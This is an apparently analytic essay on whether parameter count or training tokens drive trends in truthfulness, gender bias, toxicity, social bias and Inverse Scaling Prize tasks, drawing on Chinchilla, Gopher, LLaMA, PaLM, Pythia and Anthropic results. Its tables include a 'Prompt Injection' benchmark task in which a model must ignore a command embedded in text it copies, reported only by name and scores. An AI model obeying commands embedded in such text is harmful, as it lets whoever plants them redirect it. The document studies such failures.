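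|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| Ten | 22.9% | 43.7% | 66.7% |

Chinchilla scored 58.5% with five examples, and with none it matched Gopher's score with ten. Within the Gopher family, a 39-fold increase in parameters had raised the score without examples by 6.5 points. Chinchilla's score without examples was another 14.1 points above Gopher's, with a quarter of the parameters and about the same compute.

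Hoffmann and colleagues describe this result as "in stark contrast" to the findings of Lin and colleagues, and conclude that "better modelling of the pre-training data alone" can improve scores substantially. Compute alone can't account for a large difference between two models trained with similar compute. Parameter count alone can't explain why scores rose within the Gopher family, because Chinchilla has fewer parameters than Gopher and scored higher. Of the quantities that varied within that family, only loss correctly predicts that Chinchilla would score higher than Gopher.

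The best way to measure the effect of the extra text would be to compare Chinchilla with a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, which DeepMind didn't build. If scores rise steadily with size, that model would have scored between the two Gopher models in the table. Chinchilla's longer training and its other changes would then account for 14 to 21 points without examples, and 23 to 44 points with ten. The second range is wide because nobody knows at what size between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters the Gopher family began to benefit from examples.

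Chinchilla also differs from Gopher in having a new optimiser, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mixture of training text. The new optimiser makes it harder to credit the whole gain to training tokens. It matters less for Hoffmann and colleagues' claim about better modelling, because a better optimiser also lowers loss.

The difference in training text is harder to rule out as an explanation. Based on the proportions DeepMind gives, Gopher was trained on only a little over a quarter of the MassiveWeb pages, while Chinchilla was trained on all of them and made more than twice as many passes through Wikipedia. Chinchilla's training text may therefore have included more corrections of popular myths. Neither model was likely trained on TruthfulQA itself, since DeepMind assembled the text collection about a year before the test appeared.

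The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and DeepMind trained Chinchilla just once because of the cost. A 14-point gain is probably too large to be an accident of one training run, but a single pair can't show how truthfulness changes as developers gradually move compute from parameters to training text.

The biggest difficulty is that Lin and colleagues' main test asked for free-form answers, whereas DeepMind scored the model's choice of letter from a list. DeepMind's prompt introduced "a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI" answering multiple-choice questions, and the worked examples were other TruthfulQA questions with their correct answers. After a prompt like that, a model that predicts text well should choose the correct letter, but the same model might still repeat a superstition when asked an ordinary question. So Chinchilla's score doesn't refute the idea that models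 with lower loss imitate human falsehoods more closely.

The contrast with Lin and colleagues predates Chinchilla. Scores in the Gopher family had already risen with model size, even with the original prompt and the options hidden. Hoffmann and colleagues don't give a Chinchilla score for that version of the test, which would have been the closest comparison with the 2021 multiple-choice results.

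Chinchilla's other scores suggest that its gains came mostly from broader knowledge and better test-taking. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 67.0% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, compared with Gopher's 52.8%. That is almost the same gain in points as on TruthfulQA. On BIG-bench's task about common misconceptions, which is closer in subject to TruthfulQA, the score rose only 3.6 points, from 61.7% to 65.3%, well below the average BIG-bench gain of 10.7 points. The score on the "alignment questionnaire" rose from 79.2% to 91.3%, but on "moral scenarios", part of the MMLU exam collection, it fell from 40.2% to 36.5%.

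### Free-form answers from LLaMA

Some evidence from the original format came a year later. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, introduced a family of Meta models trained on at least a trillion tokens each. They tested it on TruthfulQA with free-form answers, which specially trained models marked in place of people:

| LLaMA model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | True | True and informative |
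|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 33% | 29% |
| 13 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 47% | 41% |
| 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 52% | 48% |
| 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 57% | 53% |

The two smaller models were trained on the same number of tokens as each other, and so were the two larger ones. In both pairs, the larger model was more truthful. Evasive answers can't explain the difference, because only 4% to 6% of answers at each size were true but uninformative. For GPT-3, the paper quotes 31% true answers at 1.3 billion parameters, 22% at about 6 billion and 28% at 175 billion.

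So the downward trend found in 2021 is not a general feature of free-form answers. The smallest LLaMA model beat a GPT-3 model of similar size by 11 points, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra training tokens because Meta also used different text and a different network design. A better test is to vary the number of training tokens while holding model size fixed, which the Pythia checkpoints make possible for smaller models.

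### Gender bias

Hoffmann and colleagues also ran both models on Winogender, the test of whom a pronoun refers to. Some of its sentences, known as "gotchas", have a correct answer that goes against the stereotype for an occupation. LLaMA's largest model is a useful third case, because it is close to Chinchilla in both parameters and training tokens:

| Sentences | Gopher | Chinchilla | LLaMA, 65 billion |
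|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.4% | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| Male pronouns | 68.0% | 71.2% | 72.1% |
| Female pronouns | 71.3% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Neutral pronouns | 75.0% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Male gotchas | 59.2% | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| Female gotchas | 66.7% | 76.7% | 75.0% |

In the Gopher family, accuracy rose with size, from 59.3% at 7.1 billion parameters to 71.4% at 280 billion. Chinchilla is smaller than Gopher but scored higher in every group, so size can't fully explain accuracy here either.

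Whether Chinchilla is less biased than Gopher depends on the measure. On "gotcha" examples, where the correct answer contradicts a gender stereotype, Chinchilla is right more often than Gopher for both male and female pronouns. But an unbiased model would do equally well with both, and the gap between male and female pronouns almost doubled, from 7.5 percentage points to 14.2. Hoffmann and colleagues note that the improvement is uneven and suggest that the benefits of compute-optimal training may also be uneven.

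I am cautious about the gap because each gotcha group has only 120 sentences. Chinchilla answers four more of the male sentences correctly than Gopher, and twelve more of the female ones. However, LLaMA has a similar gap of 11.7 points, despite having a different developer and training text. The pattern is therefore probably not specific to one training run, though it could still come from the particular sentences in the test. The overall gain of 6.9 points is more reliable because it is based on 720 sentences.

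### Toxicity without a prompt

To measure toxicity, DeepMind generated 25,000 samples from Chinchilla without a prompt and scored them from 0 to 1 with Perspective API.

| Toxicity score | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.081 | 0.087 |
| Median | 0.064 | 0.066 |
| 95th percentile | 0.230 | 0.238 |

Hoffmann and colleagues rightly call the difference in toxicity negligible. DeepMind's earlier measurement of Gopher had given a mean toxicity score of 0.075, so the two measurements of Gopher differ by as much as Gopher and Chinchilla do. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that unprompted toxicity is largely independent of how well a model predicts text. In their closing discussion, they also suggest that Chinchilla seems less affected by bias and toxicity than Gopher. The Winogender accuracies partly support this, but the toxicity scores don't.

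This comparison is a weak test of the 2021 explanations because unprompted toxicity was already flat across the Gopher family, with means between 0.072 and 0.079 from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. Larger Gopher models did produce more toxic continuations when given toxic text. Chinchilla's model card, a summary sheet at the end of the paper, mentions that toxic prompts make toxic output more likely. However, the paper gives no scores to compare with Gopher's, so the equal-compute comparison doesn't test the main 2021 toxicity trend.

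### Does toxicity rise only within a family?

Touvron and colleagues had this problem when they tried to reconcile their results with DeepMind's. They gave each LLaMA model every prompt in RealToxicityPrompts and generated the completion by always choosing the most probable next token. In a second run, they also asked the model to complete the sentence in a "polite, respectful, and unbiased manner".

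| LLaMA model | Training tokens | Mean toxicity | With the polite request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 0.106 | 0.081 |
| 13 billion | 1.0 trillion | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.107 | 0.087 |
| 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.128 | 0.141 |

They report that toxicity increases with size, especially with the polite request. Without the request, toxicity is flat across the three smaller models and rises only in the largest. That model was also the only one that became more toxic when asked to be polite, whereas prompting had reduced toxicity in Anthropic's largest models.

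Only the first and last steps in model size hold training tokens fixed, which limits what this comparison can show. The step from 13 billion to 32.5 billion parameters also adds 400 billion tokens. At the first step, there is a small drop without the request and a small rise with it. At the last step, there is a clear rise in both cases, but that result depends on one model.

Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an apparent exception, finding no difference in toxicity between Gopher and Chinchilla despite their different sizes. Touvron and colleagues suggested that this might be because Gopher, the larger model, performed worse, and that the relation between toxicity and size "may only apply within a model family".

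The suggestion is reasonable, but Gopher and Chinchilla are poor evidence for it. Touvron and colleagues compared Chinchilla's toxicity score of 0.087 with their own scores and listed several differences in method, including the sampling strategy and the number of prompts, but didn't mention that the Chinchilla samples were unprompted. Unprompted toxicity doesn't rise with size within the Gopher family either, so the comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla isn't an exception that needs explaining.

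Models of similar size trained on different text provide better support. DeepMind had measured how often at least one of 25 unprompted samples was toxic. The rate was 12% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4 (a cleaned collection of web pages), 19% for the Gopher-family model of the same size, and 42% for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Across all six sizes in the Gopher family, it ranged only from 13% to 20%. When training text makes this much difference, a plot that mixes families could easily hide an effect of size or create a false one.

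### The Pythia test

In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested the within-family idea directly. They built 425,000 prompts in 17 languages from web documents and ran 62 models on a sample of them. The prompts range from harmless to highly toxic and average about 400 tokens, much longer than the single sentences in RealToxicityPrompts. Each model generated ten continuations per prompt, which were scored with Perspective API.

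Across all the base models (those trained only to predict text), the correlation between parameter count and toxicity was 0.015, which was statistically significant but almost zero. A correlation that small could be significant only with tens of thousands of data points, so it must have been calculated from individual continuations and not from averages for each model. Differences between prompts would weaken any correlation calculated this way, so it is a rough guide to how model families compare.

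The Pythia models gave a clearer result on the English prompts, with toxicity rising with size and then levelling off near 2.8 billion parameters. Models with at least 1 billion parameters scored at least 0.3 standard deviations above the smallest model, which has 70 million. The 2.8-billion and 12-billion models differed by at most 0.1. Jain and colleagues suggest that toxic language is a rare pattern in the training text, and that only large enough models can learn and reproduce it.

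This is good evidence that size and toxicity can rise together within a family. But all the Pythia models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the rise could also reflect greater compute or fewer tokens per parameter, which fell from about 4,300 for the smallest model to 107 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The results also don't show whether the small models would become more toxic with longer training, or whether the levelling-off would happen at a different size.

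A shortage of training text probably didn't cause the plateau in toxicity, since even the 12-billion-parameter model was trained on slightly more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. Lower loss also doesn't always make a model more toxic. The 12-billion model has a clearly lower loss than the 2.8-billion one but is hardly more toxic.

The pattern also doesn't clearly hold for models that developers have trained to be safer. As size increased from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, toxicity fell and then rose in Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, but rose and then fell in Tulu 2, another tuned family. The differences were small in both families, and Jain and colleagues draw no conclusion about how size affects toxicity in such models.

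Without the polite request, toxicity is nearly constant across LLaMA's three smaller models, from 6.7 billion to 32.5 billion parameters, which fits the plateau in Pythia. The jump in toxicity at 65 billion doesn't fit, and Pythia's largest model, at 12 billion, is too small to check it. Comparing the two families' scores directly wouldn't help because Perspective API's developers retrain it often, according to Jain and colleagues, who advise researchers to score old models again instead of copying numbers from earlier papers.

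## The move from parameter count to training compute on the horizontal axis

Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and did better on almost every general test, which made parameter count hard to defend as a measure of scale. From mid-2022, researchers who compared several model families began to put training compute on the horizontal axis instead, because compute, unlike parameter count, increases when a developer trains a model for longer. But most of the available families used the same number of training tokens at every size, so their compute was roughly proportional to their parameter count and the curves kept the same shape.

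### Compute and parameters in *Emergent Abilities*

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, from June 2022, collects tasks on which small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. Its main charts plot scores against training FLOPs, and an appendix repeats them with parameter count. The researchers also considered training data important, but they didn't plot scores against it because many model families "use a fixed number of training examples for all model sizes".

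"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots results against both training compute and parameter count, and notes that the two sets of charts have similar shapes because most model families scaled compute roughly in proportion to parameters. It leaves out data because many families trained every model size on the same number of tokens. By the 6ND rule, a fixed token count makes compute exactly proportional to parameters, so charts of those families can't separate the effects of the two. The paper also says that no single proxy captures every aspect of scale, giving Gopher and Chinchilla as an example, and suggests viewing emergence as a function of many correlated variables.

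LaMDA, a Google family, is an exception. Its 13 sizes run from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters, and its token counts range from 132 billion to 674 billion in no steady order. On a set of arithmetic problems, the LaMDA models scored close to zero up to 29 billion parameters and then jumped. The GPT-3 models made the same jump at a smaller size:

| Model | Training tokens | C (FLOPs) | Arithmetic score |
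|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 300 billion | 2.31 × 10²² | Well above chance |
| LaMDA, 29 billion | 132 billion | 2.30 × 10²² | Close to zero |
| LaMDA, 69 billion | 292 billion | 1.20 × 10²³ | Well above chance |

The top two models used almost the same compute, but only the smaller one, which was trained on more than twice as much text, could do the arithmetic. This would be consistent with a benefit from longer training, although OpenAI and Google also used different text. A chart against compute shows only that LaMDA seems to need five times as much compute as GPT-3.

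### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from 27 June to 27 October 2022, was a public contest for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues report in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that it drew 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000 each. The organisers awarded no second or grand prize, in particular because many of the tasks didn't sufficiently demonstrate real-world consequences.

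Entrants had to supply at least 300 examples and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on them. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that no task could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. This was a sensible check, but it did little about the fixed token count, because GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models were each trained on the same number of tokens at every size. The contest therefore selected tasks on which models get worse with size when the amount of text stays the same. A task on which models got worse only with more training text would have produced a flat GPT-3 plot and probably would not have won.

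The organisers' announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize: Second Round Winners*, describes the results in terms of larger and smaller models. Their later paper plots training FLOPs on the horizontal axis and uses "larger" to mean trained with more compute, whether from more parameters or more data. In practice, the extra compute nearly always came with more parameters.

In a footnote, McKenzie and colleagues cite Hoffmann and colleagues for the view that compute is a better proxy for performance than parameter count. The citation only partly supports this view, since the main result in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper is that Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with about the same compute. Still, compute ranks the two models about equally, while parameter count wrongly ranks Gopher higher. McKenzie and colleagues also warn in the footnote that comparing model families by FLOPs "can be misleading", because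 families differ in their ratio of parameters to data.

Another of the paper's charts shows those differences by plotting each model's parameter count against its FLOPs. A family trained on the same number of tokens at every size forms a straight line, and more training text moves a model to the right. By the paper's FLOP counts, the GPT-2, GPT-3, OPT and Anthropic families form straight or very nearly straight lines, while the lines for Chinchilla and Google's PaLM bend.

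Gopher's curve also bends a little, although DeepMind trained all its sizes on about 300 billion tokens. DeepMind supplied its own FLOP counts, whereas the organisers calculated several of the others with the 6ND rule. For the 44-million-parameter Gopher model, DeepMind's count is 1.4 × 10²⁰, almost twice what the rule gives, probably because it includes operations that the rule leaves out and that make up a larger share of the compute in small models. Using the rule to infer that model's training tokens from the chart would give about 530 billion.

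The trends were often steep. On Modus Tollens, a test of whether a model accepts a valid logical argument, the smaller models in every family in the contest scored near 100% and the larger ones near 0%. The scores are so extreme partly because the right answer is always "Yes", so a model that leans towards "No" fails every question. On Memo Trap, where the task is to write a famous quotation with a different last word, most families got steadily worse with scale.

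McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes of inverse scaling. A model may rely on what it memorised over what the prompt tells it, imitate human errors in its training text, do an easier task that resembles the real one, or pick up an accidental pattern from the examples in the prompt. None of these depends on parameter count in particular. For example, a model could also memorise more quotations or see more human errors by training for longer.

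### The Chinchilla series was not compute-optimal throughout

The name Chinchilla suggests models with about 20 tokens per parameter. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, list the training tokens for most of the families in the contest, and only the two larger Chinchilla models come close to that ratio. The table gives their token counts for Chinchilla and PaLM, with the more exact Chinchilla sizes from *Emergent Abilities*:

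| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | C (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla series, 417 million | 314 billion | 753 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla series, 1.4 billion | 314 billion | 224 | 2.6 × 10²¹ |
| Chinchilla series, 7.1 billion | 199 billion | 28 | 8.5 × 10²¹ |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 19 | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| PaLM, 1 billion | 40 billion | 40 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 780 billion | 98 | 3.7 × 10²² |
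| PaLM, 62 billion | 780 billion | 13 | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a 400-million-parameter model needs only 7.7 billion tokens to be compute-optimal. The smallest Chinchilla model was trained on about forty times as many. The two smallest Chinchilla models have almost the same sizes and token counts as two Gopher models, so the lower ends of the two curves compare very similar models. The third Chinchilla model was trained on over a third fewer tokens than the second, and the 70-billion-parameter model on almost seven times as many as the third. Because parameters also increase tenfold in that last step, a bend in the curve there could come from either the larger model or the additional text.

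The two largest DeepMind models are still useful to compare because they used similar training compute. On Sig Figs, where models must round a number to a given number of significant figures, the Gopher family fell well below chance as its models grew, while the Chinchilla series stayed near chance. On Resisting Correction, where models must copy a sentence without fixing its mistakes, the Chinchilla series was the only one whose largest model beat its smallest.

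However, both families' performance dropped steeply at their largest size on Into the Unknown, where the model has to choose the more informative of two facts. Both also showed strong inverse scaling on Hindsight Neglect, where the model has to judge whether a bet was wise. Using compute for more training text instead of more parameters may have helped with some of these tasks, but clearly not with all of them.

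### PaLM and the U-shaped curves

Wei and colleagues ran the eleven winning tasks on PaLM models, the largest of which used about four and a half times as much training compute as Chinchilla. Performance on six tasks fell and then recovered, which they call U-shaped scaling. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and one improved throughout.

| Task | What the model has to do | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Reported trend |
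|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence, mistakes included | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
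| NeQA | Notice the "not" in a question | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | Change the end of a famous quotation | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Redefine | Use a symbol's new meaning | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the more informative fact | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
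| Prompt Injection (loss, lower is better) | Ignore a command inside the text to copy | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |

The 1-billion-parameter model wasn't in Google's original PaLM paper. Wei and colleagues say it followed the same training protocol, but it was trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion. From this model to the next largest, parameters increase eightfold, training tokens almost twentyfold and compute more than 150-fold. Each of the two later steps multiplies both parameters and compute by eight or nine and leaves the number of tokens unchanged. On a logarithmic scale, the three steps are therefore about equally wide when the axis shows parameters, but the first takes up more than half the width when it shows compute.

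On Modus Tollens, the U-shape depends entirely on the 1-billion-parameter model. The scores go from 100% to 0% and then up to 76%, so without that model they only rise. The same is true of Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction. On Sig Figs, the score also falls between 8 and 62 billion parameters, from 37.8% to 26.8%, before reaching 59.9%. Both of those models were trained on 780 billion tokens, so a change in the amount of text can't explain the dip. NeQA and Memo Trap also dip at 62 billion parameters, although Memo Trap drops by only 2.5 points.

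The paper's opening chart averages the ten tasks that use accuracy. The scores above give averages of 52.7%, 36.5%, 40.3% and 55.9%, which rise steadily if the smallest model is left out. Modus Tollens accounts for ten of the sixteen points lost between the first two models.

Some of the inverse results depend on the same model. Without it, Pattern Match Suppression is flat at about zero, and the loss on Prompt Injection rises, then falls to slightly below where it started. Only Redefine and Into the Unknown still end clearly lower.

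GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models also went from near 100% to near 0% on Modus Tollens as they grew, with the number of training tokens fixed or nearly so. PaLM's early decline therefore need not be an artefact of the 1-billion-parameter model's shorter training, and a small PaLM model trained on 780 billion tokens might well have scored high too. But the PaLM results don't separate the effect of size on the first drop from the effect of twenty times more text.

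The recovery is easier to interpret because the training text stays the same from 8 to 540 billion parameters, while tokens per parameter fall from 98 to 1.4. Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction improved at both increases in size, even though the largest model was badly undertrained by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The improvement could have come from more parameters, more compute or both, but it could not have come from more text.

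Wei and colleagues' tentative explanation is that small models can do neither the real task nor an easier "distractor" task that resembles it, medium-sized models do the distractor task, and large models learn to ignore it. They describe these stages in terms of model size, but a model might also go through them as it trains for longer. The contest's tests of partly trained Anthropic models provide more direct evidence about that possibility.

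McKenzie and colleagues also have doubts about three of the six U-shapes, because the largest PaLM model still scored below the smallest on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. Adding one worked example to the prompt made all four inverse tasks U-shaped or flat. When the example included the reasoning, every PaLM model scored above 99% on Modus Tollens.

### Uncertain token counts

Researchers need a model's training token count to place it on the compute axis, but developers often published that figure unclearly or not at all. Early versions of *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* listed 850 billion tokens for Anthropic's models. A later version corrected this to 400 billion, the number Askell and colleagues give, which cut the 52-billion-parameter model's compute from about 2.65 × 10²³ FLOPs to 1.24 × 10²³. Nobody could have spotted the error from the trend, because it moved the whole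 family to the right by the same distance on a logarithmic axis and left the curve's shape unchanged.

The wrong number probably came from another set of Anthropic models. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They had the same design and training set-up as the earlier models but were trained on 850 billion tokens. Anthropic thus had pairs of models that differed mainly in training length, which were needed to test the 2021 trends.

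Kadavath and colleagues used the longer-trained models to study whether models can predict if their own answers are correct. They saw no inverse scaling on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the answer options. Among the earlier Anthropic models, larger ones had done worse on a version that scores each answer without listing the options, so the two results differ in format as well as training length.

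*Emergent Abilities* uses the models trained on 850 billion tokens and reports that token count correctly. However, one of its tables lists the training compute of the 52-billion-parameter model as 2.65 × 10²² FLOPs, a tenth of the correct value and less than the table lists for the 12-billion-parameter model.

For GPT-2, McKenzie and colleagues had to estimate the number. They took GPT-3's collection of text, at 570 gigabytes and 400 billion tokens, and assumed the same number of tokens per byte for GPT-2's 40 gigabytes:

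$$\frac{400 \times 10^9}{570} \times 40 \approx 28 \times 10^9$$

This estimates the size of GPT-2's collection, but the training compute also depends on how many times the model went through it. A second full pass would double the compute. A model can also train on fewer tokens than its collection contains, as GPT-3 did when OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens from a collection of 400 billion.

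The same problem affects OPT. McKenzie and colleagues put the training compute of its 175-billion-parameter model at 1.89 × 10²³ FLOPs, based on 180 billion tokens, while Wei and colleagues put it at 3.15 × 10²³, which implies 300 billion. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of about 180 billion tokens and a learning rate that falls over 300 billion. The 180 billion figure is therefore probably the size of the collection, and the models probably trained on some of the text more than once.

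The organisers had no FLOP count for GPT-4, so they printed its scores beside the charts instead of plotting them on the axis. GPT-4 did almost perfectly on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra but scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. Without its token count or parameter count, readers can learn little from these results about which part of scaling made the difference.

### Social bias in BIG-bench and later tests

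A trend in social bias from BIG-bench, a shared collection of tests, shows why token counts matter for alignment metrics in particular. The trend comes from BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. In BBQ's ambiguous contexts, the text doesn't contain enough information to answer, and a biased model answers with a stereotype. According to McKenzie and colleagues, BIG-bench's 2022 evaluation found that larger models showed more bias on tasks like this, across gender, religion, race, ethnicity and nationality. They attribute the trend to imitation of the training text.

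They describe the bias trend by model size and don't mention training tokens. *Emergent Abilities* does the same, but it also takes LaMDA scores on other tasks from BIG-bench and lists those models' token counts. If the bias trend also comes from the LaMDA models, it compares models trained on different numbers of tokens. Between 29 and 137 billion parameters, the token count rises from 132 billion to 674 billion. An increase in bias over that range could be due to the fivefold increase in text as easily as to the nearly fivefold increase in parameters. An increase among the smaller models would be harder to attribute to text, because their token counts go up and down as size increases.

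*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which compared models from many developers, found that bias in ambiguous BBQ contexts rose with accuracy on the test. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most biased. Only two other models showed similar bias, T0++ with 11 billion parameters and Microsoft and Nvidia's TNLG v2 with 530 billion. Most of the rest leaned slightly against the stereotypes. The similar bias of T0++ and TNLG v2 fits poorly with a simple size trend, although T0++ had also had extra training to follow instructions.

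Researchers continued to plot bias against model size after 2022. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) tested models after further training on human preferences and found that accuracy in ambiguous BBQ contexts rose with size. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) reports that bias generally increased with size on Spanish and Catalan versions of the test. In the EuroLLM family, for example, the 9-billion-parameter model was less accurate in ambiguous contexts and more biased than the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Some models also did badly when the text contained the answer. The researchers suggest that weak question answering may hide bias, since a small model that picks answers nearly at random will look fair.

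*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) calculates correlations between bias and parameter count across model families. In its comparative setting, the correlation was significant for gender, race and religion on StereoSet, a test of stereotyped associations, but for none of them on BBQ. These models differ in much more than size. Some are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, so "parameter count" can mean either all the parameters or only those active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026) uses the active parameters to calculate compute.

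Model families in which every model is trained on the same number of tokens are still common. *UberWeb* lists 36 trillion training tokens for each of three models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. That is about 21,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 4,500 for the largest.

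## Separating size from training tokens with checkpoints

Testing a model's checkpoints shows how its score changes with training tokens while its parameter count stays the same. Eight model sizes with eight checkpoints each give 64 combinations of size and tokens. A comparison of the eight sizes at a single token count covers only eight of them.

On a grid of model sizes and checkpoints, compute and tokens per parameter can vary independently of size. For example, Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model had used the same compute after 64 billion tokens as the 2.8-billion-parameter model had after 32 billion, but the smaller model had seen 46 tokens per parameter and the larger one 11.

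### Anthropic's models at 15 points in training

McKenzie and colleagues had a grid like this for the Inverse Scaling Prize. They tested eight Anthropic models, from 1.6 million to 52 billion parameters, at 15 checkpoints between 34 million and 400 billion tokens. The table summarises how performance on the eleven winning tasks changed during training:

| Task | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
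| Hindsight Neglect | Worse | Worse |
| NeQA | Worse | Worse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Worse | Worse |
| Sig Figs | No decline reported | Worse |
| Into the Unknown | Flat at the smallest sizes, some improvement at middle sizes | Worse |
| Redefine | Better | Better, then worse |
| Memo Trap | Better | Better, then worse |
| Repetitive Algebra | Better | Better, then worse |
| Prompt Injection | Better | Better, then worse |
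| Resisting Correction | Worse, then better | At 52 billion: worse, better, then worse again |
| Modus Tollens | Flipped several times | Flipped several times |

Longer training alone can make a model worse at a task, and on three tasks it did so at every size. On Pattern Match Suppression, where the model has to break a repeating pattern, accuracy dropped sharply at around a billion tokens in every model except the smallest, where it dropped later. The other models differ about 4,000-fold in size and in the compute they had used by then, so the timing of the drop depended much more on tokens than on size or compute.

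A likely reason is that models learn to copy patterns at about this point. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that induction heads, the parts of a network that continue repeated sequences, form at about 2.5 billion tokens. It also cites evidence that several such mechanisms appear in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. Learning to copy would also explain why accuracy on Resisting Correction, which rewards exact copying, jumped at around a billion tokens in most of Anthropic's models.

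For the four tasks on which larger models improved and then declined, the conclusion from a fixed-token sweep depends on when training stopped. A sweep at 400 billion tokens measures the larger models after their decline, while one at fewer tokens might have measured them while they were still improving.

### A regression on size and tokens in Pythia

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, measured the effects of model size and training tokens. They tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, after 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 300 billion tokens. Their twelve tasks were the ten multiple-choice winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize and two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, MC1 and MC2. In MC1, a model is correct if it gives the one true answer a higher probability than any false answer. In MC2, which can have several true answers, a model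 is correct if the total probability of the true answers is higher than that of the false ones.

For each task they fitted a regression of the form

$$M = \beta_0 + \beta_N\, n + \beta_D\, d + \beta_{ND}\, n\,d + \text{error}$$

where M is accuracy, n is the logarithm of parameter count and d is the logarithm of training tokens. They rescaled each variable to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. β_N is then the effect of size at an average token count, and β_D is the effect of tokens at an average size. The last coefficient, β_ND, is the interaction, which measures how the effect of size changes as training gets longer.

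The table gives each effect's t-value, which is its coefficient divided by its standard error. Negative values mean lower accuracy. The last column, calculated from the t-values, shows how much of the variation in accuracy the regression explains.

| Task | Parameters | Tokens | Interaction | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA-MC2 | −24.72 | −23.89 | −12.02 | 96% |
| TruthfulQA-MC1 | −10.90 | −11.45 | −2.97 | 81% |
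| Memo Trap | −10.05 | −11.34 | −9.71 | 84% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | −3.20 | −9.58 | −6.37 | 70% |
| Hindsight Neglect | −4.22 | −4.69 | −2.88 | 44% |
| Resisting Correction | 5.13 | 5.63 | −1.89 | 51% |
| NeQA | 0.79 | −0.08 | 2.45 | 10% |
| Modus Tollens | −0.16 | −2.13 | −1.50 | 10% |
| Repetitive Algebra | −0.49 | −2.11 | −1.00 | 9% |
| Into the Unknown | −0.31 | 2.04 | 0.02 | 7% |
| Redefine | 0.60 | −0.79 | −1.53 | 5% |
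| Sig Figs | −0.59 | −0.74 | −1.46 | 5% |

On the first five tasks, larger models did worse, longer training made models worse, and longer training hurt larger models more. All three effects are statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

These results rule out, at least for Pythia, the explanation that larger models were less truthful in the 2021 trend because they had fewer tokens per parameter. If that were the cause, longer training should have raised the TruthfulQA scores, but it lowered them.

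These results fit Lin and colleagues' explanation better, since closer imitation of the training text should lower scores whether it comes from more parameters or more training. On MC2 the two effects were almost equal. Converted back to the original scale, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the score by about 0.9 standard deviations, and a tenfold increase in tokens lowered it by about 1.0. The score could therefore depend on training compute or on loss, with no special role for size.

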